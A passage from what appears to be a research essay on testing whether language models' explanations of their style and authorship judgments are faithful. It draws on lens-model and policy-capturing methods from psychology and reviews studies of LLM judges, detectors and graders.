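Psychologists had the same problem with human experts. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied Egon Brunswik's lens model, first developed to study visual perception, to the judgments of clinical psychologists. The model describes someone who uses observable cues to infer a quality they can't observe directly, such as a patient's intelligence. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, each cue has an "ecological validity", which is how strongly it relates to the quality itself, and a "cue utilization validity", which is how strongly it relates to the judgment.

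*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a study by one of Hammond's students in which ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from an inkblot test. A regression on four cues, fitted to a clinician's judgments of 39 patients, predicted that clinician's judgments of the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85. Some clinicians used cues that had no bearing on IQ, and others neglected cues that did.

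When a model guesses whether a person or a machine wrote something, it is easy to confuse whether a cue is valid with whether the model used it. Present participial clauses are a valid cue because, as Nieth and colleagues found, they are more common in most machine text than in human text. A model that cites them has given a good reason for suspecting a machine, but it may have based its guess on something else. Patil's simple classifier also measures validity, since it learns which words go with the right label.

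There is usually no independent right answer for formality or quality, which leaves only the judge's side of the lens to study. Dhami and Mumpower report that researchers use this one-sided version, called policy capturing, more than any other. In one typical study, of British bail decisions, 81 courtroom judges decided 41 hypothetical cases that varied on nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were repeats, included to measure the judges' consistency, and the researchers held out another seven to test the fitted models. The judges ranked the cues by importance only after deciding the cases.

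The same procedure works for ratings of style. The researcher collects verdicts on many texts, standardises the verdicts and the register features, and fits:

verdict = *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*z*ₖ + error

Each *z* is a feature's z-score, and each *b* is a feature's estimated weight. The weight is the expected change in the verdict, in standard deviations, when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the other features in the equation stay the same. Fitting picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. If the judge has stated how much each feature matters, the researcher can compare the stated weights with the estimated ones.

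A feature's weight describes a general pattern in the judge's ratings. Its contribution to one verdict is that weight multiplied by the feature's z-score in the text. Sentence length may have a large weight, but if a text's sentences are of average length, their length doesn't help explain why the text is rated above average.

### What the method found in people

In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the studies that compared stated and estimated weights, most of which had tested clinical psychologists or stockbrokers. According to Nisbett and Wilson, the review concluded that people had poor insight into their own judgments, and that every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost all of the studies had also found some agreement, since they knew of hardly any other evidence that people could report such influences accurately.

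They put the agreement down to training. Clinicians learn which test scores indicate severe illness, so they could probably write down sensible weights before seeing any patients. To rule this out, Nisbett and Wilson proposed "causal theory controls", in which the researcher also asks for the person's weights before they see the cases, or asks what weights the average clinician would use. The person's report on their own judgments is a sign of insight only if it predicts the estimated weights better than these other answers do.

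Language models need the same control, because their training data includes style guides. If a judge model says that passives matter to its formality ratings, the researcher can ask what weight a typical English teacher would give them, or put the question to a different model. If these answers predict the judge's estimated weights as well as its own explanation does, there is no evidence that the judge drew on information about itself. Its stated reason can still be faithful if it happens to follow the textbook, but that gives no grounds for trusting an explanation from a judge with more unusual habits.

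Nisbett and Wilson ran an experiment that is close to an edit test, in which a researcher changes one property of a text, keeps the rest as constant as possible and records how the verdict changes. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some students, they cut a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made a difference of less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale of emotional impact, but 86 percent of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. The description was in the text and the students' reason for being moved was plausible, but that reason was wrong. Students who had not read the description predicted about the same effect as the others reported, as one would expect if both groups relied on common sense about what makes a scene moving.

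*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their results could be explained by demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about which answer the experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that such hints might have affected the *Rabbit, Run* study. Asking a model "How did the passives affect your rating?" raises the same problem, because the question suggests that they did. It is safer to ask an open question first, and later to include a few features in the list that are unlikely to matter.

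### A worked example

Suppose a model's formality ratings depend on sentence length with a weight of 0.6, and on abstract nouns with a weight of 0. The two features correlate at 0.7, since writers who use long sentences also tend to use many abstract nouns. Everything else that affects the ratings is unrelated to either feature. The correlation between abstract nouns and the ratings is then:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0 = 0.42

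Abstract nouns predict the ratings fairly well without affecting them. If the model explains a high rating by pointing to many abstract nouns, and the text does have many, the reason passes the check against the text. It also helps an observer predict how the model will rate other documents, which would count in its favour under the definition in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. But the reason is unfaithful as a claim about what caused the rating.

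A regression that includes both features gives the right answer. With two standardised features, the weight for abstract nouns is their correlation with the ratings, minus the part that comes through sentence length, divided by the share of their variance that sentence length doesn't account for:

(0.42 − 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0 / 0.51 = 0

An edit test leads to the same conclusion. The ratings don't change when the researcher removes abstract nouns and keeps the sentences the same length, but they fall when the researcher shortens the sentences and keeps the nouns.

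| | Sentence length | Abstract nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the rating | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Weight when the regression includes both | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average fall in the rating after an edit lowers this feature by one standard deviation | 0.60 standard deviations | none |

These values assume unlimited data. With 200 texts, the 95 percent margin of error on the weight for abstract nouns would be about ±0.16, small enough to distinguish 0.42 from 0. With 30 texts, it would be about ±0.44, which is too large to do so.

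Human raters seldom give enough verdicts to estimate their individual weights. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to chatbot responses in a median of six conversations each. They estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, and the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. A language model can rate thousands of texts, so researchers can estimate its weights far more precisely than one person's.

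### From a stated reason to a feature

To compare stylistic reasons with weights, a coder first has to decide which feature each reason refers to. Patil could search the explanations for the words the classifier relied on, but that won't work for style, because an explanation can complain about passives without containing any. The coder also has to record each reason's direction, since "long sentences" might raise a formality rating but lower a clarity rating.

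| Stated reason | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| "Many passives" | passives per 1,000 words |
| "It never says who did what" | passives without a *by* phrase, perhaps also nominalisations |
| "Long, winding sentences" | average sentence length, subordinate clauses per sentence |
| "It sounds conversational" | score on Biber's first dimension |
| "Wordy" | number of words, compared with other answers to the same request |
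| "It flows well", "a distinctive voice" | no agreed count |

Automatic rules for coding stated reasons can miss many of them. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect comments asking a chatbot for shorter answers. About 77 percent of the comments the rules flagged were such requests, but the rules found only an estimated 22 percent of all such requests. A search for the word "passive" would likewise miss the reason "It never says who did what". It is better to have at least two people code the reasons independently, without seeing the counts or the weights, and to report how often they agree.

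A sensible-looking measure can also fail to capture the quality a reason names. Chen and colleagues measured how "factual and informative" a response was by its numbers and capitalised words. After they accounted for the other features, this measure had almost no relation to how factual people found the responses, while longer responses did seem more factual. They also found that people who said they valued a quality gave little or no extra weight to the measure designed for it, but did give higher ratings to chatbots that other people perceived as strong on that quality. A mismatch between a stated reason and an estimated weight may therefore come from a poor measure.

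How well a count captures a quality can depend on who is judging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that word count correlated at 0.87 with LLM judges' ratings of verbosity, but at only 0.44 with people's ratings. "Wordy" therefore mostly reflects length when it comes from those models, while people often seem to mean something more by it.

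A researcher might use a second model as a blind rater for "flow" and "voice". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) combines mechanical counts with judgments by a separate model, which saw pairs of texts in random order and did not know which experimental condition each came from. This keeps the rater from favouring the expected result. But it replaces a count with another model's opinion, and the two models may share mistaken ideas about what makes writing flow. The rater's judgments therefore belong in a separate column from the counted features. The results should also include the share of reasons that nobody can code. Otherwise a model could look faithful because most of its reasons were too vague to test.

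### Objections

Register features are correlated, and separating their effects statistically takes a lot of data. If sentence length and abstract nouns correlated at 0.95 instead of 0.7, a researcher would need about five times as many texts for the same precision. Researchers can reduce the correlation by choosing texts that combine the features in less common ways, such as noun-heavy texts with short sentences. However, Brunswik urged researchers to sample cases from the situation they want to draw conclusions about, and unusual texts may bring out unusual behaviour in the model. It seems best to estimate the weights on ordinary texts and use edits to separate the features further. If the edits can't separate them either, the evidence supports only a conclusion about the features together, for example that the model responds to dense, noun-heavy prose.

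Edits can't separate features perfectly. Changing *the allocation of funds* to *how they allocate funds* removes an abstract noun and keeps the number of words the same, but adds a pronoun and a present-tense verb. Testing several ways of removing the nouns is more convincing than testing one, because each has different side effects.

Something outside the list of features may also affect the verdicts. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and none of them gave position as a reason. Measuring the stockings could not have revealed the effect of position. An LLM judge's verdicts could similarly depend on the order of two texts, which researchers can randomise, or on the topic, which they can add to the regression.

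In the worked example, leaving sentence length out of the regression would give abstract nouns a weight of 0.42 instead of 0. Including an imperfect measure can also inflate the weight, though by less. Suppose the model responds to how complicated the sentences are, and average sentence length shares 80 percent of its variance with complexity. Abstract nouns would then get a weight of about 0.14, only because the regression adjusts for complexity imperfectly. A small estimated weight is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters, however many texts there are.

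The repeated ratings give a rough idea of how much the regression misses. In the example, sentence length accounts for 36 percent of the variance in ratings (0.6²). If the model gives nearly the same rating every time it sees a text, most of the remaining 64 percent comes from stable influences that the regression leaves out. An explanation that cites one of these influences may be faithful, and the regression can't show otherwise.

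The equation also assumes that the judge adds up the features, each with a fixed weight. Suppose a judge likes sentences of around 20 words and marks a text down for anything much shorter or longer. Sentence length could then get a weight near zero even though it affects nearly every verdict. Similarly, passives might raise the quality rating of a lab report and lower that of a love letter, and the two effects might cancel out. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if the process isn't additive, the importance of a single cue may be difficult or impossible to assess. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues called clinicians' inferences nearly identical to multiple regression, but Dhami and Mumpower quote him admitting decades later that he had overemphasised the technique.

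Researchers can add nonlinear terms and interactions to the regression, fit separate weights for each register, and check every version on held-out texts. A good fit still doesn't show how the language model reaches its verdicts, since a different process could produce much the same ones. Edit tests need fewer assumptions because they compare two versions of the same text. But an average over many edits can also hide opposite effects, so the individual results matter.

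Finally, an explanation may leave reasons out. Mentioning only passives doesn't necessarily deny that sentence length matters, especially if the model was asked for its main reason. Matton and colleagues count omissions against faithfulness, but whether that is fair depends on the question. I would separate the share of cited features that affect the verdicts from the share of influential features that the explanations cite. The model can also be asked to state a weight for every feature on a fixed list, which removes the ambiguity of omissions. The list has to include features that nobody thinks of as virtues. Of the twelve features in Chen and colleagues' data, response length was the most strongly associated with people's ratings, although the survey of their priorities didn't cover it.

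### The steps of a full test

Nobody seems to have published a test that does all of this for a model's own stylistic judgments with a full set of register features. It would go roughly as follows:

1. Collect several hundred texts of the kind the model will judge in practice, long enough for stable counts. Keep some of them back to check the regression later.
2. Ask the model for its verdicts alone, and repeat some texts to see how much the ratings vary from run to run. Then ask for verdicts with explanations, and check whether the request for reasons changes the ratings.
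3. Ask the model how much weight it gives to each feature on a fixed list. For comparison, ask what weights a typical reader would give, and put the same question to another model.
4. Have coders translate each stated reason into a feature and a direction, without seeing the counts or the ratings. Record the reasons that have no agreed measurement.
5. Count the features and compare them with a suitable reference corpus. This gives the textual accuracy of each reason. If a reason is false, ask the model in a new session to point out the feature, in case it has misread the text.
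6. Regress the verdicts on the standardised features, along with topic and text length. Test the equation on the texts kept back, then compare its weights with the stated weights and with the answers collected for comparison.
7. Edit texts to change the features that the explanations cite, and also some influential features that they don't cite. Count the features again after each edit to make sure that the right one changed and the others stayed roughly constant. Ask for each new verdict in a fresh session, because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, a chat model may otherwise change its answer merely to fit the earlier conversation. Compare the change in the verdict with the ordinary variation between runs, and with the effect of equally large edits that leave the cited feature alone.

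## Checking whether explanations describe the text correctly

Several studies have already checked whether a model's reasons are true of the text, which is one part of this test. Most concern authorship, either whether a machine wrote a text or whether two texts have the same author. People usually judged the explanations, and the results depend a good deal on what they had to decide.

### Reasons for calling a text machine-written

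Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, had six models write texts to match 1,000 human texts from a public benchmark. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and a larger and a smaller model from each of the Llama 3.3 and Qwen2 families. The same models then judged whether a person or a language model had written each text, and explained why. To check the explanations, the researchers drew 100 texts at random from each model's output and 100 from the human texts. Three co-authors, all computer science undergraduates, marked the explanations as accurate or inaccurate. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement).

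The detailed results cover three of the models. Each cell shows how many explanations the annotators rejected.

| Model | Right about a machine text | Right about a human text | Wrong about a machine text | Wrong about a human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 of 64 (20.3%) | 37 of 78 (47.4%) | 28 of 36 (77.8%) | 20 of 22 (90.9%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 of 56 (37.5%) | 23 of 60 (38.3%) | 34 of 44 (77.3%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
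| Qwen2-72B | 24 of 60 (40.0%) | 19 of 69 (27.5%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 24 of 31 (77.4%) |

GPT-4o recognised 78 of the 100 human texts, but the annotators rejected nearly half of its explanations for those correct verdicts, compared with a fifth for machine texts. Qwen2-72B shows the opposite pattern, so human texts aren't simply harder to explain. Over all 200 verdicts, the annotators rejected between 49 and 56 percent of each model's explanations.

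These figures almost certainly come from the two-way task, although the caption says they come from the three-way task, in which the models could also answer "undecided". Ji and colleagues discuss the figures in their section on the two-way task, and the counts have no category for undecided texts. The counts also imply average F1 scores of about 71, 58 and 64 for the three models, which are closer to their published scores on texts by GPT-4o in the two-way task (73, 58 and 64) than in the three-way task (80, 62 and 72).

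Ji and colleagues sorted the rejected explanations into three types:

- **Inaccurate features.** The explanation relies on something vague, superficial or misinterpreted. For example, a model attributed a passage on quantum entanglement to a machine because of its technical terms, although human experts use such terms too.
- **Hallucinations.** The explanation cites a feature that the text doesn't have, or that the text contradicts.
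- **Incorrect reasoning.** The explanation identifies a real feature but draws a faulty conclusion from it. In one case a model wrote that a formal tone suggests a human author, added that language models can imitate this tone, and concluded that a language model wrote the text.

Only hallucinations clearly misdescribe the text. The passage on quantum entanglement does contain technical terms, so that explanation is true of the text but a poor reason for the verdict. In a similar case from the annotators' guidelines, a model's explanation cites a text's structured argument and impersonal tone, and the guidelines recommend marking it "inaccurate" because people can write that way too. The 47.4 percent figure therefore does not measure how often GPT-4o described human texts incorrectly.

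False statements seem to have been much less common. Hallucinations made up 2.2 percent of GPT-4o's rejected explanations when the verdict was right and 10.9 percent when it was wrong. If those shares apply to the counts above, GPT-4o hallucinated in about 3 percent of its 200 explanations, Qwen2-72B in about 4 percent and Llama 3.3 70B in about 8 percent. These are rough minimums, because some of the "misinterpreted" features may also have been misdescribed. Still, they don't fit Ji and colleagues' statement that hallucinations are a dominant source of error.

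The annotators rejected nearly all explanations of wrong verdicts, partly because the marking rules required them to decide whether an explanation correctly justified the verdict, and hardly any explanation can justify a wrong one. Adding the "undecided" option raised GPT-4o's explanation score on its own texts from 67 to 72, but this increase also depends on the marking standard, because the annotators themselves voted on which texts counted as undecidable.

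Nobody used a tagger in Ji and colleagues' study, and even a simple word count would have helped. One explanation they list as a hallucination says that a physics passage repeats "gravitational waves" and "breakthrough". The passage contains "gravitational waves" twice and "breakthrough" once, so the explanation is right about the first and wrong about the second.

### Which claims fail most often

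Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *CAVE*, separated truth from relevance more clearly. They trained a small model, based on Llama 3 8B, on explanations written by GPT-4 Turbo to decide whether two documents have the same author. The model discusses eight features in turn and answers yes, no or maybe for each. Three annotators read its explanations for 150 pairs of film reviews, blog posts or fan fiction. They judged separately whether the cited details occur in the documents, whether the description is factually correct (for example, whether a text called formal is formal), and whether the yes, no or maybe follows from it.

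The table shows how many of the 150 explanations all three annotators approved on the first two questions.

| Feature | Cited details occur in the documents | Description is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 63 (42%) | 103 (69%) |
| Special characters and capitals | 87 (58%) | 116 (77%) |
| Acronyms and abbreviations | 110 (73%) | 124 (83%) |
| Sentence structure | 126 (84%) | 133 (89%) |
| Expressions and idioms | 130 (87%) | 137 (91%) |
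| Writing style | 136 (91%) | 137 (91%) |
| Tone and mood | 140 (93%) | 138 (92%) |
| Anything else relevant | 142 (95%) | 127 (85%) |
| All features | 77.8% | 84.6% |

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the model hallucinates in the remaining 22.2 percent of cases. That figure is probably too high, since it includes explanations on which the annotators disagreed. Even so, the differences between features are large enough to matter. Explanations of punctuation were the worst by far, and often mentioned ellipses or parentheses that weren't there.

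Ramnath and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at features that depend on individual characters. Another likely reason is that punctuation claims are easy to refute. A reader can quickly check whether both texts use parentheses, but can't easily prove that a blog post isn't "reflective". Almost any text has "a mix of short and long sentences". The high scores for tone and sentence structure may therefore be partly due to vague claims.

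People also make mistakes when they check small details. In a sample that Ramnath and colleagues gave their annotators as a guide, an explanation says that two blog posts both use ellipses, and that the first uses colons and parentheses, which are less common in the second. In their model answer, they mark the ellipses and parentheses as hallucinated and note that both posts have colons. A search of the posts finds colons in both and no parentheses, but it also finds an ellipsis in the second post. The claims that failed most often are the ones a program can check most easily and reliably.

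Some automatic checks don't compare the explanation with the text, so an explanation can pass even if it cites parentheses that don't exist. Ramnath and colleagues' consistency score, for example, tests whether the model's eight smaller answers agree with its final answer, and at least 99 percent of the model's outputs passed.

*InstructAV* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared models' explanations with reference explanations written by ChatGPT, which had been given the right answer. The scores measured overlap in wording and similarity in meaning, so a model could raise its score by repeating ChatGPT's mistakes. Three people also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. On film reviews, the best of the trained models averaged 4.24 for relevance, 3.98 for reasonableness and 4.03 for persuasiveness. Persuasiveness is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. None of the ratings required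 anyone to count. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that computational methods capture frequencies better than people do, and propose including them in future evaluations.

### Descriptions of style without a verdict

Some researchers simply ask a model to describe a text's style. Yang and Carpuat told small Llama models to analyse a sample text using Biber's register analysis, and then to rewrite another text in the style they had described. Yang and Carpuat did measure Biber's features, but they used them to score the rewrites. They turned each text into a list of numbers based on the features and calculated:

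closeness to the sample = (1 + cosine similarity between rewrite and sample) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same profile and −1 when they have opposite profiles. A low score could mean that the description was wrong or that the model failed to follow a correct description well, so the score is weak evidence of whether the description was true.

Yang and Carpuat did notice that some descriptions named the opposite of the target style. In one task, the models had to make informal sentences more formal by imitating samples, but they tended to describe the samples as informal. Yang and Carpuat suspect that the samples were formal only in comparison with the input. "Informal" may well have been accurate relative to English in general, but it was wrong relative to the sentences the models had to rewrite. When the prompt asked for a contrast between the sample and the input,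 a classifier judged 89 percent of the rewrites about entertainment to be formal, compared with 35 percent without the contrast.

In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) compiled 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use compound sentences for clarity", and had three models answer questions while following one to ten of them at a time. They then trained a program to recover the instructions from a numerical representation of each answer's style. For comparison, they asked Ministral 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to describe the style of the answers directly. They adapted one of the prompts from Yang and Carpuat's Biber-based prompt.

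Kim and Jurgens scored each description by how closely it matched the original instructions, using shared words, similarity of meaning and another model's rating. They report that the directly prompted descriptions scored lower than instructions picked at random.

This is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it seems. If the instruction was to use compound sentences, a description of the answer as polite and full of contractions could be true and still score badly. The random instructions also had the right format, which raises their scores on shared words. And the model that wrote the answer may not have followed its instructions. Counting the compound sentences in the answers would show whether it had, and the same counts could be used to check the descriptions.

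### Checking "frequent passives" with a tagger

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that goes part of the way towards an automatic check. It helps people understand why an authorship program matched a text to a particular author. The tool shows GPT-4o's descriptions of style next to grammatical frequencies from a program called Gram2Vec, and highlights examples of each in the texts. Gram2Vec finds its examples by rule, but GPT-4o chooses the examples for its own descriptions, so it is checking its own claims. Highlighting also can't verify a claim about frequency, because one passive doesn't show that a text has many.

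Suppose a model says that a 500-word report has "frequent passives". To check this automatically, a researcher would:

1. Run a tagger on the report and count the passives.
2. Run the same tagger on several hundred 500-word passages from a suitable reference corpus.
3. Decide, before looking at the report's count, how high a count has to be to qualify as "frequent".
4. Call the claim true, false or too close to decide, with a margin for the tagger's errors.

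The third step matters most. At the average rate in the 125-text case study, a 500-word passage would have 3.8 agentless passives. The thresholds below are based on that study's mean and standard deviation, assuming the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts that vary more than chance alone would explain.

| Meaning of "frequent" | Passives needed in 500 words |
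|---|---|
| More than the average passage | 4 |
| More than three quarters of passages | 6 |
| More than nine tenths of passages | 9 |

A report with six passives meets the first two standards but not the third. None of these standards is the single correct meaning of "frequent", so it makes sense to report the result for more than one. Another option is to ask readers which passages seem to have frequent passives and use the threshold that best matches their answers. With counts this small, a single tagging error can change the result. If the threshold is six, it is reasonable to treat counts of five, six and seven as too close to decide unless somebody checks the passives by hand.

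With many explanations, a researcher can test claims of frequent passives without choosing a threshold for "frequent". The researcher compares every text whose explanation mentions frequent passives with every text whose explanation doesn't, and calculates the percentage of pairs in which the first text has the higher rate of passives, counting ties as half. A result of 50 percent means the claims carry no information about passives, while 90 percent means they reflect a real difference, even if the model's threshold for "frequent" is unknown.

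Each explanation should also be checked against other texts from the same collection. If "a mix of short and long sentences" is true of 95 percent of the texts it was written about and 95 percent of the others, its high accuracy means very little. A claim about frequent passives that is true of 80 percent of its own texts and 30 percent of the others is far more informative, even though it is wrong more often.

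### Results for newer models

Most of these figures come from models that are now well out of date. A follow-up by several of Ji's co-authors, *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 2026 models were right 93.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 52.0 percent for the oldest group.

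Yuan and colleagues also examined 840 explanations that six of the models gave for 140 texts, searching for words associated with eight kinds of cue, such as structure, personal voice and specific detail. GPT-4o mentioned structure in 91.4 percent of its explanations when it correctly identified a machine text, but in only 33.3 percent when it mistook one for human writing. Yuan and colleagues point out that these figures measure how often explanations mention a cue, not whether the text has it. The search also ignores negation, so "lacks concrete detail" counts as a mention of specific detail.

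They then had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the explanations with the texts, and told it to distinguish an accurate observation about a text from a valid inference about who wrote it, which Ji's annotators didn't have to do. They report patterns and examples but no accuracy rate. Nobody seems to have published how often the stylistic reasons given by 2026 models are true of the text. A correct verdict can come with a false description, so the fact that GPT-5.5 was right about all 140 texts doesn't show that its explanations were accurate.

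Even if every explanation described its text accurately, that wouldn't show why the models reached their verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 attributed a GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice to a person, citing its coherence and specific examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attributed the same text to a machine, citing its predictable transitions and uniform tone. All of these descriptions could be true. Another model, Mixtral, mentioned coherence or transitions in 83.3 percent of its explanations for machine texts it identified correctly and in 85.6 percent for those it mistook for human writing. If the texts were all coherent, those explanations would pass a check against the text, but coherence alone couldn't explain why Mixtral called some of them human and others machine-written.

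A failed check is more conclusive than a passed one, but only about whether the description is correct. If an explanation cites parentheses and the text has none, a reader shouldn't use the explanation to learn how the text is written. It might still be faithful, as with the misread possessives.

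## Which measured features predict a model's verdicts, and whether its explanations mention them

Comparing a model's verdicts on many texts can suggest which features influenced them. If its scores rise with sentence length across thousands of texts, sentence length may be one reason for the scores, whether or not the model's explanations mention it.

### Longer sentences, higher scores

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics grade work from the country's universities on a scale from one star to four. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, took 99,277 journal articles from the 2021 round. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini) had already scored them for an earlier study. The models saw only the title and abstract, and followed the REF's instructions to its own reviewers. Kousha and Thelwall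 averaged the models' scores and calculated their rank correlations with simple measures of the abstract's style. These are the results for 500 articles in Clinical Medicine:

| Measure of the abstract | Correlation with ChatGPT's scores | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 0.306 | 0.150 |
| Syllables per word | 0.220 | 0.039 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 0.329 | 0.124 |

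The Flesch-Kincaid grade level is a readability formula that combines the first two measures. Two of the paper's tables seem to have their captions swapped, so the syllable figures appear under a Flesch-Kincaid caption. The running text and the full-dataset results both support the version above.

On its own, the correlation of 0.306 wouldn't say much about ChatGPT. Better research may simply need longer sentences, because a complicated study takes more words to describe. Anyone who graded the articles well would then tend to give higher scores to long sentences without caring about them. The expert scores indicate how much of this to expect. Suppose quality is the only thing that connects sentence length with either set of scores. Then:

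ChatGPT's correlation with sentence length = *a* × *b*

the expert's correlation with sentence length = *a* × *c*

Here *a* is the correlation between sentence length and quality, and *b* and *c* are the correlations of ChatGPT's and the expert's scores with quality. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *b*/*c* = 0.306/0.150, or about 2. So ChatGPT's scores would have to correlate with quality about twice as strongly as the expert's, even though ChatGPT was given only the title and abstract. For syllables per word, the ratio is more than 5. It seems more likely that something besides quality connects long words and sentences with ChatGPT's scores.

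This argument depends on the expert scores, which have a serious weakness. The REF's scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the scores for these 500 articles are Thelwall's own estimates. Thelwall works in a school of information and journalism, and one person's estimates of clinical research may be quite noisy. The abstract of the version in press at *Scientometrics*, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, refers to "article quality scores" in this comparison. Kousha and Thelwall also used the real panel results, giving each article the average grade of the department that submitted it. For 9,602 clinical articles, words per sentence correlated at 0.266 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.039 with these averages. But a department's best and worst articles get the same average, which weakens the correlation between these averages and any other measure.

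The third comparison uses citations, which don't depend on Thelwall's judgment. In several biomedical and science subjects where ChatGPT gave higher scores to complex abstracts, the correlation between complexity and citation rates was weaker and usually negative. None of the three comparisons is ideal, but their results agree in direction.

The abstracts' grade level correlated significantly and positively with ChatGPT's scores in 23 of the 34 REF subjects, but with the departmental averages in only nine. In six subjects, including Education and several humanities, departments with more complex abstracts had significantly lower averages. Abstract length had no consistent effect. ChatGPT's scores rose with length in History (0.218) and fell with it in Clinical Medicine (−0.311), so a single weight estimated across all subjects would not fit either subject.

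Kousha and Thelwall say they did not test cause and effect. The type of research might explain the difference between ChatGPT and the experts, even if quality doesn't. They cite an earlier study of tourism research in which ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to papers with complex statistical methods and lower scores to surveys. Complex methods may take longer words and sentences to describe, so scores that favor those methods could appear to favor the prose. Comparing ChatGPT with experts doesn't rule this out, because the experts may not favor the same methods.

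Kousha and Thelwall also report only ChatGPT's scores and didn't examine its explanations, although one of their prompts asked it to comment on each abstract's originality, rigour and significance before giving an overall score. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Kurt, 2025) notes that ChatGPT writes a report to support its scores, but that its internal processes remain opaque. It would be worth knowing whether the comments on papers with long sentences praised only their rigour.

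### People rely on surface features too

Models do not always depend more on surface features than people do. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compares essay scores from people and from a range of models. Essay length correlated at 0.73 with the human scores, but its median correlation with the models' scores was only 0.42. Among 36 badly mis-scored essays that the paper examines, the 24 that the models marked too low were long (a median of 674 words, against 340 in the whole sample), and the 12 that they marked too high were short (a median of 236).

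Part of this gap may arise because the models' scores are more bunched than people's, which tends to weaken a rank correlation. The models gave 97 percent of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while people gave those scores to 85 percent. Length also accounts for some of the agreement between models and people. Adjusting for it reduced the median correlation between their scores from 0.53 to 0.36.

Essay scores are at least supposed to measure quality. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied a judgment with no right answer beyond one person's reaction. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. Chen, Chen and Li paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight models to play the person who wrote the post and say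 whether each reply had changed their view. The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Separate regressions for people and models then predicted the verdicts from nine features of the text, including these six:

| Feature | Odds ratio for people | Odds ratio for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| A link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
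| *We* and *our* in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Definitive words in the reply, such as *certainly* | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| *I* and *my* in the post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with more successful persuasion, and one below 1 means it is associated with less. Length is the strongest predictor for both people and models, and again slightly stronger for people. The two groups differ most clearly on vocabulary, as people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new words, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post's wording.

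The last row is the most interesting for register analysis, because first-person pronouns are a standard register feature. The models were more likely to change their stated position when the post contained many of them. Chen, Chen and Li found no such effect in people, but their design makes that comparison meaningless. Every post appears with equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, so the human success rate is 50 percent for every post, however many times its writer says *I*. The comparisons for features of the replies don't have this problem. The result for the models also stands, although it may be due more to the topics people discuss in the first person than to the pronouns. For example, a model might be more likely to change its position on somebody's private habits than on tax policy.

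The weights also depend on the prompt. When the prompt asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, most of the weights moved closer to those for people, but the weight for *I* and *my* grew even larger. An explanation that is faithful under one prompt may therefore be unfaithful under another, even for the same model and text.

Every verdict in this study came with a written justification. Chen, Chen and Li had GPT-5.1 rate how much belief change each justification expressed, and used those ratings as a second measure of the verdicts. They didn't check whether the justifications mention any of the nine features.

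Human readers also differ in which features they value. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, fitted a separate model to each reader's preferences among short stories, using 17 textual features and 101 readers from five datasets. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the second, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes and the emotional course of the story. A claim that a language model gives more weight to long sentences than people do may therefore hold for only one of these groups. Marco and colleagues also found that a method that allows features to interact predicted preferences better than a simple weighted sum.

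### Do explanations mention the predictive words?

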